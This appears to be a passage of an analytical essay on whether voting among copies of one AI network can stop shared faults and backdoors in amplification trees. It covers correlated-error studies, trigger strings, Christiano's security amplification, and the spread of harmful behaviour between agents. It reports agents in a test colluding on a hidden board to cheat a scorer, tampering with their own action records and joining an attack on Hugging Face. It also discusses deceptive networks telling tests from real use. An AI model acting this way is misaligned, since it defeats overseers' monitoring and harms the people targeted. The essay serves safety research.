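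These averages also apply only if nobody chooses the questions to cause a failure. The log-file backdoor would hardly affect the average failure rate, but an attacker who knows the trigger string can include it in the input to every copy that votes.

Programs written by AI show the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee predicted. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the human programmers. They ran 48 programs from many different models on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected under independence, and many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues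 (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed, but less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model.

### How many votes are the copies worth?

A common way to summarize shared error is the correlation ρ between the errors of two voters. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each voter is right with probability a, the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters is

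a(1 − a) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

This is the variance that a smaller group of independent voters would have. The size of that group is the effective number of voters,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

a formula that *Hidden Clones* credits to Kish (1965). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ at 0.3. They are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of attempts would be worth only 1/ρ, or 3.3.

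Chen's formula for the common-shock model gives a correlation, ρ, of about 0.50 for the shared network when p and q are both 1 per cent. Three copies are then worth 1.5 votes, and no number of copies is worth more than about two. If q falls to 0.01 per cent, ρ rises to 0.99 and three copies are worth barely more than one vote. The network is more reliable, but nearly all its remaining errors are shared. Extra copies therefore help least when call errors are rare, which is when separately trained networks help most.

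The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each voter in two groups errs on 1 per cent of questions and ρ is 0.4, so that the effective number cannot exceed 2.5 in either group. In the first group, all the voters fail together on 0.4 per cent of questions and otherwise err independently 0.6 per cent of the time. In the second, 2.5 per cent of questions are hard, each voter gets a hard question wrong about 41 per cent of the time, and no voter errs on the rest. With three voters, the first group does better, failing on 0.41 per cent of questions against 0.89 per cent for the second. With 101 voters, the first group still fails on 0.40 per cent, while the second fails on about 0.07 per cent and would keep improving with more votes.

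Chen proves that for three or more voters, average error rates and pairwise correlations cannot determine how often they are all wrong. In a test of 67 different models on 330 mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1 per cent. They all failed on 5.2 per cent, although that is only 17 problems. To estimate the floor for copies of one network, developers therefore have to run the copies on questions with known answers and count how often they all fail.

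## How far do copies of one model fail together in experiments?

The most direct test of copies is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). It used Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can simply look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Fifteen open-weight (publicly downloadable) models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 problems. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 copies. All the copies in a team received the same prompt and answered before seeing one another's answers.

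Such answers can be wrong by a factor of thousands, so Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten. If the true number is 1 million and a model answers 100 million, its error is +2. A team's answer is the average of its members' answers on this scale. Averaging gives teamwork a better chance than voting does, because an overestimate can cancel an underestimate, whereas wrong votes can't cancel each other.

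### The error that thirty copies share

The error of a single answer has three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all problems, c is its average extra error on this problem, and u is the deviation of this one answer. Suppose the true number is 1 million and three copies answer 80, 100 and 125 million. Their log10 errors are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Averaging removes the small differences between the copies, but the team is still wrong by a factor of 100.

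Let A be the variance of c from problem to problem, and B the average variance of u within a problem. The share of the variance that all copies have in common is

ρ = A / (A + B).

ρ is also the correlation between the errors of two copies, so it can be used directly in the formula for the effective number of voters. For the median model, ρ was 0.906, which made thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

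The deviations, u, were practically uncorrelated between teammates, as the theory of voting assumes, with correlations from −0.010 to +0.032 across the 15 models. Real teams also did about as well as artificial teams that Fortuna and Bertalanič built by drawing at random from all of a model's answers to a problem. On a given problem, then, the copies' answers varied independently around a shared wrong value.

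As a result, for the median model, a team of thirty copies had an average error only 1.7 per cent smaller than a single copy's. For the best model, it was 5.4 per cent smaller. To see how much averaging could have helped, the researchers ran a simulation in which they gave each error a random sign, so that the copies' answers were centred on the truth. Teams of thirty then cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

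Fortuna and Bertalanič could explain only a little of the shared part. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling its answers towards about a million, but this tendency accounted for 17 per cent of A in the median model. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5 per cent of the problems, and removing them changed the models' average errors very little, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause either.

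Making the copies' answers more varied did not help much. For four of the models, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.4 to 1.0. The spread of answers within a team roughly quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1 per cent at most.

In one trial, splitting each estimate into factors made the answers worse. Five different models listed the factors, and a program multiplied them. The teams' average error rose by about half an order of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. The program made the arithmetic reliable, but the models had chosen the wrong factors, and multiplying several bad guesses can produce a larger error than guessing the answer directly.

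### Debate brings agreement without accuracy

After giving their first answers, the copies read their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. In teams of five, the spread of answers fell by 93 per cent. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with exactly the same number on half or more of the problems. The shared part of the error barely fell, with a median change in A of −0.9 per cent. After debate, a team's error was 2.1 per cent below that of a single copy, although the team used fifteen times as much computation.

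Even this gain may not have come from the debate. In a second set of runs, some copies revised their answers without seeing the other copies' answers, and they improved at least as much as the copies that debated. A software fault garbled some of the answers shared within teams, but excluding the affected teams did not change the result.

In Christiano's voting procedure, the agents talk before they vote. Copies like these would settle on one answer, but that answer would usually be about as wrong as the ones they started with. An overseer who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

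These figures may not fully apply to an amplification tree. The ρ of 0.906 depends on the problems as well as the models. On 500 Fermi problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, ρ was 0.887. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, it was 0.763, and one model's teams of thirty reduced their error by 21.7 per cent, although the median reduction was still only 2.1 per cent. The models were also fairly small, with eleven of the 15 having fewer than 15 billion parameters. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the modes in which models reason at length before answering, did not test leading commercial models, and gave the models nothing to look up. The nodes in a tree of stronger models with access to reference material might share less of their error, but nobody has run the same test on such a tree.

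### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Shared weights explain only part of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors correlated at 0.591 between answers from different models, compared with 0.906 between two answers from the same model. Replacing the copies with different models would therefore leave roughly two-thirds of the correlation, and thirty such answers would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. The models may have learned from similar text, or the problems may mislead any solver, but the data cannot separate these causes.

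Wrong votes do the most harm when they agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

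Models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even across companies and architectures. Progress alone may therefore not solve the problem, because better models make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

A vote among different models can still be useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was 74.6 per cent, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of them, so the paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote was less accurate than Gemini partly because the models shared mistakes and partly because weak models' votes counted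 as much as strong models' votes.

The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and attributes the gap between this figure and the vote's score to correlated errors. But the figure is little evidence of the group's knowledge, because each question had four options, and if 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7 per cent of the time.

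Forecasting experiments give a similar result, with similar caveats. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation was inevitable because each outcome is either yes or no. Two forecasters who say 50 per cent to everything have identical errors, even if they share no sources. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

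Software engineers met the same problem 40 years ago, in the experiment that Ron and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

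Some of these joint failures came from different programmers making the same mistake. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the specification required. The students shared no code, only the specification, similar training and the difficult parts of the problem, whereas copies of a network share all of these and their weights too.

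### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for voting among copies comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

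A single small model, GPT-4.1-mini, generated all the moves. Each call received the rules, a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers for each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer to the next step.

Suppose a call is wrong with probability q, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, and calls are independent. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins a step with probability

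1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^k).

Meyerson and colleagues put the error rate for ordinary-length answers at around one in 1,000. At that rate, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k at 3, the chance of a wrong result is about one in a billion at each step and about one in 1,000 for the entire run. The run would fail about 65 per cent of the time with k at 2.

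This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers checked before the main run. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. If the errors had always fallen on the same steps, about ten steps would have failed twice. The check ruled out heavy overlap in errors, but it was too small to rule out a handful of steps in a million that fail repeatedly.

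The full run contained such steps. Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps if errors were independent and equally likely. The number was much higher when they counted every answer, including very long ones and ones whose format needed repair. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which both votes were wrong.

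One step still needed 18 votes. In several calls, the model mistook the wrong end of a list for the top of a stack, so it overlooked the disk it should have moved and chose an illegal move. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for this step all contain the same illegal move, but they record the resulting position in two ways. MAKER counted these as separate answers, which split the votes for one mistake, and the right answer won.

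If the model had preferred the wrong answer on even one step, more votes would have made that answer more likely to win. If 60 per cent of calls had given the same wrong answer, the right answer would have won only 23 per cent of the time with k at 3, and less than 2 per cent with k at 10. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and they call correlated errors of this kind an open problem.

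Several features of the puzzle make such a step unlikely. The prompt contains the strategy, so a call only has to follow instructions. The steps are all alike, and each has one right answer, so a program can check whether answers match exactly. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance and used them to compare models before choosing one. They would probably have noticed if GPT-4.1-mini had a blind spot for a common type of move, and picked another model.

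The problems for which Christiano designed amplification have few of these advantages, since they have no answer key and often have more than one good answer. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test tasks in which the model must also do the planning. In a preliminary experiment, copies of GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems recursively and voted on both the splits and the solutions, much as the nodes of a tree with voting would. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

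The results of MAKER and the Fermi experiment are consistent. In both, the copies' errors on any given question were close to independent. Extra votes removed nearly all the error in MAKER's puzzle because the most common answer was nearly always right. In the Fermi problems, the typical answer was itself wrong, so collecting more answers only gave a more precise estimate of that wrong answer.

### Why wrong answers say little about dispositions

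All of these experiments appear to count honest mistakes, since there is no reason to think the models got Fermi problems wrong on purpose. Christiano worries most about faults in a model's dispositions. A network disposed to deceive might answer every test question correctly, so the tests would find no correlated errors, but all of its copies could still misbehave together in real use.

Scattered wrong answers helped MAKER, but they would not help here either, because copies that pursue the same bad goal have a reason to choose the same harmful answer.

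The experiments do not give an estimate of p, the chance that training produces a faulty network. Running a model 350 times on a question shows only how that one set of weights behaves. To estimate p, researchers would have to repeat the training many times and count how many of the resulting networks had the fault.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about dispositions, although nobody planned it as an experiment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software, and meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, where they worked together on cheating the test's automated scorer. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These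 figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices.

METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal OpenAI research model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

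The agents that joined the attack differed from those that did not mainly in when they were active. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very soon. Most of the roughly 500 that never took part therefore seem to have been inactive at the time, so the overall count of 700 joining out of 1,200 makes the group look more divided than it was.

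According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A tree that relied on copies of this model to stop one another would need them to do more than recognize bad behaviour.

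The agents were not independent in the way the Fermi teams were, so the 90 per cent can't be treated as a measurement of a shared fault. They read the same messages, and a few acted as coordinators and handed out work. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. A single agent's decision could also spread to hundreds of others. We can't tell how much of the agreement came from the weights and how much from the messages without a comparison, such as different models on the same board or copies of one model that could not communicate.

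The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the behaviour was not limited to one set of weights. But both models came from the same developer, so they may have picked up similar tendencies in training.

Most copies also did not show the disposition. Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI launched found the board, and most of those had been given an impossible task by accident. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which gave the agents assigned to them a reason to look for a way to cheat. A test with only solvable tasks might have shown little of this behaviour.

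Even on the board, at least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, but only about 7 per cent are known to have done so, in small tests. Copies of a network with a bad disposition can therefore differ in how far they act on it, depending on what they read, when they read it and chance.

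These percentages are uncertain because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. METR found no specific case in which the copies lied, but could not rule it out.

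## Can splitting a task into small pieces keep a shared fault from acting?

A shared fault does no harm until a node reads something that sets it off. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents that never found the message board took no part in the attack. Developers who can't remove a fault, or don't know about it, might therefore try to control what each node reads.

Christiano's version of this idea, security amplification, combines agents into a group that is harder than any of its members to lead into bad behaviour with a crafted input, which he calls an attack. He concedes that voting can't achieve this. If a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage a joint project, it would also persuade ten copies of him who read it.

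### Pieces too simple to contain an attack

Christiano hopes that attacks have to be complicated. A group of copies splits every query into simpler ones until the questions are too simple to split further. If even the simplest attack on one copy is more complex than these questions, enough splitting can keep any copy from receiving an attack. The group is then harder to attack than any member, and a group made of such groups should be harder still.

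This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines asking a thoughtful person to produce queries at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting query Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A query that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Complexity therefore depends on how rare a query is, regardless of its length.

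In half of the draws, the person picks a random query, starts to answer it, and outputs one of the subqueries that come up. If every query leads to N subqueries, and Q′ can come from any of the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ must be at least as simple as its parent if no parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. This means nobody should be able to guess the parent from the subquestion with much confidence. In the 85-node tree, N is 4, so each subquestion should fit at least eight equally common parents. "Is a failed login at 3 a.m. suspicious?" easily meets this condition because it could come from an inspection of almost any company's servers. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

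He also suggested a way to test whether simple queries are safe. One person who writes a random query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that if they looked for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so their year's work would equal 20 million to 2 billion random queries. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack on a careful person, and pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, and he did not know where in that range attacks would begin to appear.

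### Answering a question that no copy has read

The group also needs a way to answer a query without any member reading all of it. Christiano's proposal, meta-execution, uses messages that contain a little text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the agent. A copy sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer, start a new copy, ask another copy a question, or return an answer. For example, five copies might each read one word of a five-word sentence, while another copy, which knows only that the sentence has five words, asks them what their words mean.

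Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase, and nobody knows which phrase. If an attacker types the phrase, each word goes to a different copy and no copy fails. The three words could still appear together in a message that one copy writes to another. Christiano suggested that copies could vary their wording at random, so an attacker couldn't force the phrase to appear. It might still appear occasionally by accident, but a vote could deal with that.

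A misleading argument is harder to handle, because some copy has to judge it. The copies could judge each step separately and then judge whether the steps together support the conclusion. But Christiano couldn't rule out an argument that stays convincing at every level of inspection, which would limit the group's security however often developers repeated the process. He later noted that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible.

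Splitting a task into small pieces also makes the group less capable. If no copy reads a whole French sentence, translations get worse, and after enough splitting the group may have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept an overseer who could answer only the billion most common queries. A billion queries corresponds to 30 bits, slightly above the level at which he felt safe.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, doubted that such an overseer could remain corrigible. To help someone without taking control from them, you have to understand what they mean and what they would object to, and people can't fully break these skills into steps. An overseer who had learned only from fragments would take requests too literally. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave half of it to Wei Dai for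 points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

### When a network takes the person's place

The argument so far concerns attacks on a person. Once a network fills the nodes, the complexity of the simplest attack depends on the network's weights. Christiano acknowledged that security amplification removes only weaknesses inherited from the person, and that developers must deal separately with those that the learning process introduces. A backdoor is a weakness introduced by the learning process.

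Christiano's definitions suggest how a backdoor would affect his complexity threshold, though he did not work this out himself. A trigger can be very short, whereas it may take a long argument to corrupt a careful person. A random string of eight letters and digits is one of 2.8 trillion possibilities, so it has a complexity of at least 41 bits. A test with 10⁸ random queries would almost certainly miss it, yet it fits in one log line. Splitting the line into words doesn't help if the string counts as a word. The copies would have to work character by character, and then they could hardly judge whether the line was suspicious.

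A trigger can also be a common word, such as "router", that appears in many ordinary subquestions. Christiano thought it fair to give up on an agent that fails on a common phrase, because it isn't secure enough to start with. Testers would probably find such a trigger quickly if they could recognize the bad behaviour.

The most troublesome trigger would be a feature of the subquestions, such as the format a parent node uses to write to its children. A tester who gave the network only whole questions would never set off the fault, which would then act in all 84 nodes below the root once a question was split. Other triggers cannot be produced in advance, in either testing or training.

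Developers can test a network much faster than a person, so in this respect a network is easier to secure. The Fermi experiment alone collected more answers than the number of queries Christiano's ten people would write in a year. If 10⁸ random queries caused no failure, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 100 million such queries would cause one. The 850,000 calls in the first round of the 85-node example would then contain fewer than 0.03 failures on average, if their questions resembled the test queries. Such testing protects well against accidental failures, but not against an attacker who knows the trigger.

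The network writes the subquestions as well as answering them, but Christiano's measure assumes they come from someone well-meaning. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, judges that a network in an amplification tree has little incentive to exploit copies of itself, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. But FAR.AI considers the network highly capable of doing so, since the network may have information about its own weaknesses. If one part of the tree turned hostile, its answers could "infect" the rest.

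FAR.AI also reports an experiment on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo resembles an amplification tree because it chooses each move by a tree search that uses one network to evaluate many possible positions. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attack still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps.

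So extra calls to one network did not remove its weakness. The experiment doesn't test meta-execution, because KataGo's network takes the whole board as input at every call.

### From one activated node to many

Splitting the original input protects a node only from outside text, but nodes also read each other's output. A node with a backdoor might copy the trigger into its subquestions, and a node that has accepted a bad argument might repeat it.

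Suppose the text from each activated call reaches b other calls and activates each with chance s. Each activated call then activates b·s others on average, so the spread tends to grow if b·s is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics of epidemics to derive the same threshold for AI agents. In that paper, b is the number of agents to which an affected agent passes its work before it recovers or someone stops it, and s is the chance that each one adopts the bad behaviour.

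With b = 4 and s = 0.5, the value is 2. If the root of the 85-node tree is activated, the fault spreads to an average of 2 of its children, 4 of its grandchildren and 8 nodes at the bottom, or 14 of the other 84 nodes. With ten levels below the root instead of three, the average would be 2,046. The spread can still die out by chance, and does so about 9 per cent of the time in a very deep tree.

If only a third of the nodes are susceptible, b·s falls to 0.67. An activated root then activates fewer than two other nodes on average, however deep the tree is.

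But when the susceptibility lies in the weights, a tree filled by one network can't have this mixture, because all its nodes share the same weights. If training had a one-in-three chance of producing a susceptible network, there would be full spread in one case out of three and no spread in the other two. Using different networks in different nodes could provide the mixture.

The spread also depends on which way the text travels. A node sends questions to four children but returns its answer to only one parent, so on the way up b is 1 and the spread can't grow. With s at 0.5, activation that starts at the bottom of the 85-node tree reaches the root one time in eight. But the root can give a bad answer without being activated, because it may pass on something false from below.

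The nodes may also have more connections than a diagram of the tree shows. Wu and colleagues started two containers (separate software environments) with the standard settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. The first container could read a file in the second over their shared network until the researchers switched off the first container's network access.

### How far harmful behaviour spreads among agents

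Wu and colleagues measured something close to s, although not in an amplification tree. They gave four models 20 simulated tasks, such as releasing software or responding to a security incident. In normal versions of the tasks, the models did something harmful 0 to 5 per cent of the time. In another version, a different agent had already started to carry out a harmful request, and the models were told to continue its work. They did the harmful act 40 to 95 per cent of the time, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they received the same request directly.

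If every node that did harm also passed on the behaviour, three recipients per node would be enough to exceed the threshold with s at 40 per cent, and two would be enough with s at 95 per cent. The real values of s for a tree could be much lower. The models received the bad work as if it were part of their own history, which is probably more persuasive than an answer from another node. The bad work came from a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals, not from a copy of the model under test. Each model tried each version of a task only once, and Wu and colleagues measured whether it did harm, not whether it would lead others to do the same.

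Experiments show that a belief can also spread between copies of one model. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, set up teams of six agents for a programming project and instructed one agent to spread a belief. They counted another agent as converted only if it clearly argued for that belief in its own notes. Mostly harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to protecting whales, spread among copies of almost every model. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

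The choice of model therefore determined whether a whole team was at risk from the harmful belief, as you would expect if susceptibility lies mainly in the weights. Adopting the belief did not always lead to serious harm. In one set of 20 trials, agents probed the computer system around them only once.

Adoption was low when the message had to pass through an intermediate agent to reach the rest of the team. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept their files but not their memory of the conversation. Some messages that the researchers had developed for this setting kept spreading over ten meetings, but their content often became milder. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Such a warning might do less against a backdoor, since a trigger doesn't have to persuade the model.

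Individual nodes can differ widely from the average value of b·s. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how many others each affected agent then affected. Even among agents affected early enough to have time to spread the behaviour, 43 per cent affected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 62 per cent of the further cases. An agent's position in the network influenced how far the behaviour spread. In an amplification tree, nodes near the root have the most nodes below them, so their subquestions are probably the most important to check.

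Filters that look for suspicious text may not be enough. According to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), which cites earlier experiments, misaligned behaviour can spread between models as they interact, without any specially prepared text. These small shifts could add up across hundreds of agents even if no single message looks like an attack.

### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

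Small pieces might also be safe because they limit what each node can see and do. In the tree that defends a company's computers, a bottom node might judge one log line or one router setting. It has no map of the company's network and no authority to change anything, so it might be unable to do much harm even if its neural network had a bad disposition.

This assumes that only a part that understands what it is doing can cause harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for handling Chinese symbols, so that the whole system converses in Chinese. The man can't express his own taste in restaurants in that conversation. Yudkowsky argued that good people who operate a machine they don't understand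 similarly can't make it act on their values.

He also asked how agents who could each learn algebra in a day might together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If none of them understood the method, they would in effect be running an AI they didn't understand, and their good intentions would not influence it.

Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, in which a search for whatever scores best by some measure may turn up harmful actions. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize this way internally, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could carry out misaligned optimization together, and that amplification would then fail.

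One of Christiano's examples shows how easily this could happen. The first question in the tree is what the user wants, and the answer is a description of the user's values. The next question is which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look harmless, but the description may be wrong, and the best way to satisfy a wrong description may be to stop the user from correcting it. Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to keep listening to the user.

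Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces without a larger process that is not visible in any one piece. Christiano hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks for which they expected different results.

Eric Langlois, a winner of Christiano's prize, made a related objection. Meta-execution is Turing-complete, which means that its simple operations can be combined to run any program. Langlois suspected that any tree useful enough to answer general questions would be too. An attacker could then write an input that makes the tree run any program they choose, even though each node performs only a harmless step. Langlois compared this to a hacking technique in which the attacker takes over a program by stringing together pieces of its own code. William Saunders added that the less each node sees, the harder it may be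 for the system to detect such an input.

These objections apply even if every node is sound. A fault in the shared weights adds another problem, which doesn't depend on the arguments in this exchange. Suppose an intruder escapes notice only if three nodes all report falsely, one on the firewall, one on the logins and one on the backups. If each node ran a separately trained network with a 1 per cent chance of a fault that would make it misreport, and the faults were independent, the chance of all three misreporting would be one in a million. If all three ran the same network, the chance could be as high as 1 per cent.

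The copies wouldn't need to exchange messages or know about one another. If the network had learned to treat every trace of a certain intruder as harmless, each copy would report the traces it read as harmless, and together these false reports would hide the break-in. Something similar may have happened at the start of the Hugging Face incident. Wu and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell how the agents converged on one message board. The agents may have had an unnoticed channel between them, received the same information in their tasks, or each found the board independently.

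### What a node with little context cannot know

A single log line may not show whose server it came from, whether the server is real, or what would happen if the node reading it lied. This hinders a deceptive network, which has to tell tests from real use. It has to treat test lines and live lines the same way if it can't distinguish them. Suppose developers plant lines with known answers in 1 per cent of the 850,000 calls in a round, and the network lies at random on about one line in 1,000. The chance that it answers all 8,500 planted lines honestly is about 0.02 per cent.

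Hiding the context does not help against faults that depend only on a line's content. A blind spot can cause misses even when the network knows nothing about the situation, and a backdoor can act on its trigger alone. A network can protect one intruder just by recognizing that intruder's traces, and planted lines won't reveal this unless they contain those traces.

The protection is also weakest at the root, where a single node can do the most damage. The root's input reveals what the question is about, and the root can change the answer by itself. In a tree of copies, it has the same disposition as the nodes at the bottom. Meta-execution could hide much of the content from the root too, but with the loss of ability that Christiano accepted and the loss of oversight that Saunders described.

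Christiano's condition for simpler subquestions gives a rough idea of how much can be hidden from a node. If every subquestion in the 85-node tree could have come from any of eight equally likely parents, a bottom question could have come from as many as 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 root questions. A copy disposed to sabotage only one of those root questions would usually misidentify the one it was working on.

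Real subquestions may reveal much more than this, since a file name or a date can identify a company. A parent node also has good reason to explain what a subquestion is for, because this helps an honest copy answer usefully, but the same explanation would help a deceptive copy decide when to lie.

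## Does a fault pass through distillation into the next round?

A newly distilled network can end up with a fault in three ways. It may copy bad behaviour visible in the old network's answers, or pick up a trait of the old network from answers that look harmless. The training may also create a fault that the old network never had.

### Copying bad answers

If some log files in the training questions contain the backdoor's trigger string and the tree reports those files as clean, the new network trains on examples that pair the trigger with a false report. Developers could remove these examples only if they could tell the reports were false.

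It may not take many such examples. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models from three open-weight families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to refuse any request that contained the string "tq". Smaller student models then learned from the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. When the string always came at the end of the prompt, the students refused 95 to 97 per cent of new requests that contained it. When it was placed at random, the refusal rate was 16 per cent for Qwen, 47 for Llama and 79 for Gemma. For Qwen with the string at the end, 60 examples were too few to pass on the backdoor.

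Some students learned the backdoor without a teacher. The researchers also trained students on human-written answers, with the refusal added by hand to the same 150 prompts. Llama and Gemma students still learned to refuse about 90 per cent of the time when the string was at the end. An attacker who can insert question-and-answer pairs into the training data can therefore plant a backdoor even if the old network is sound.

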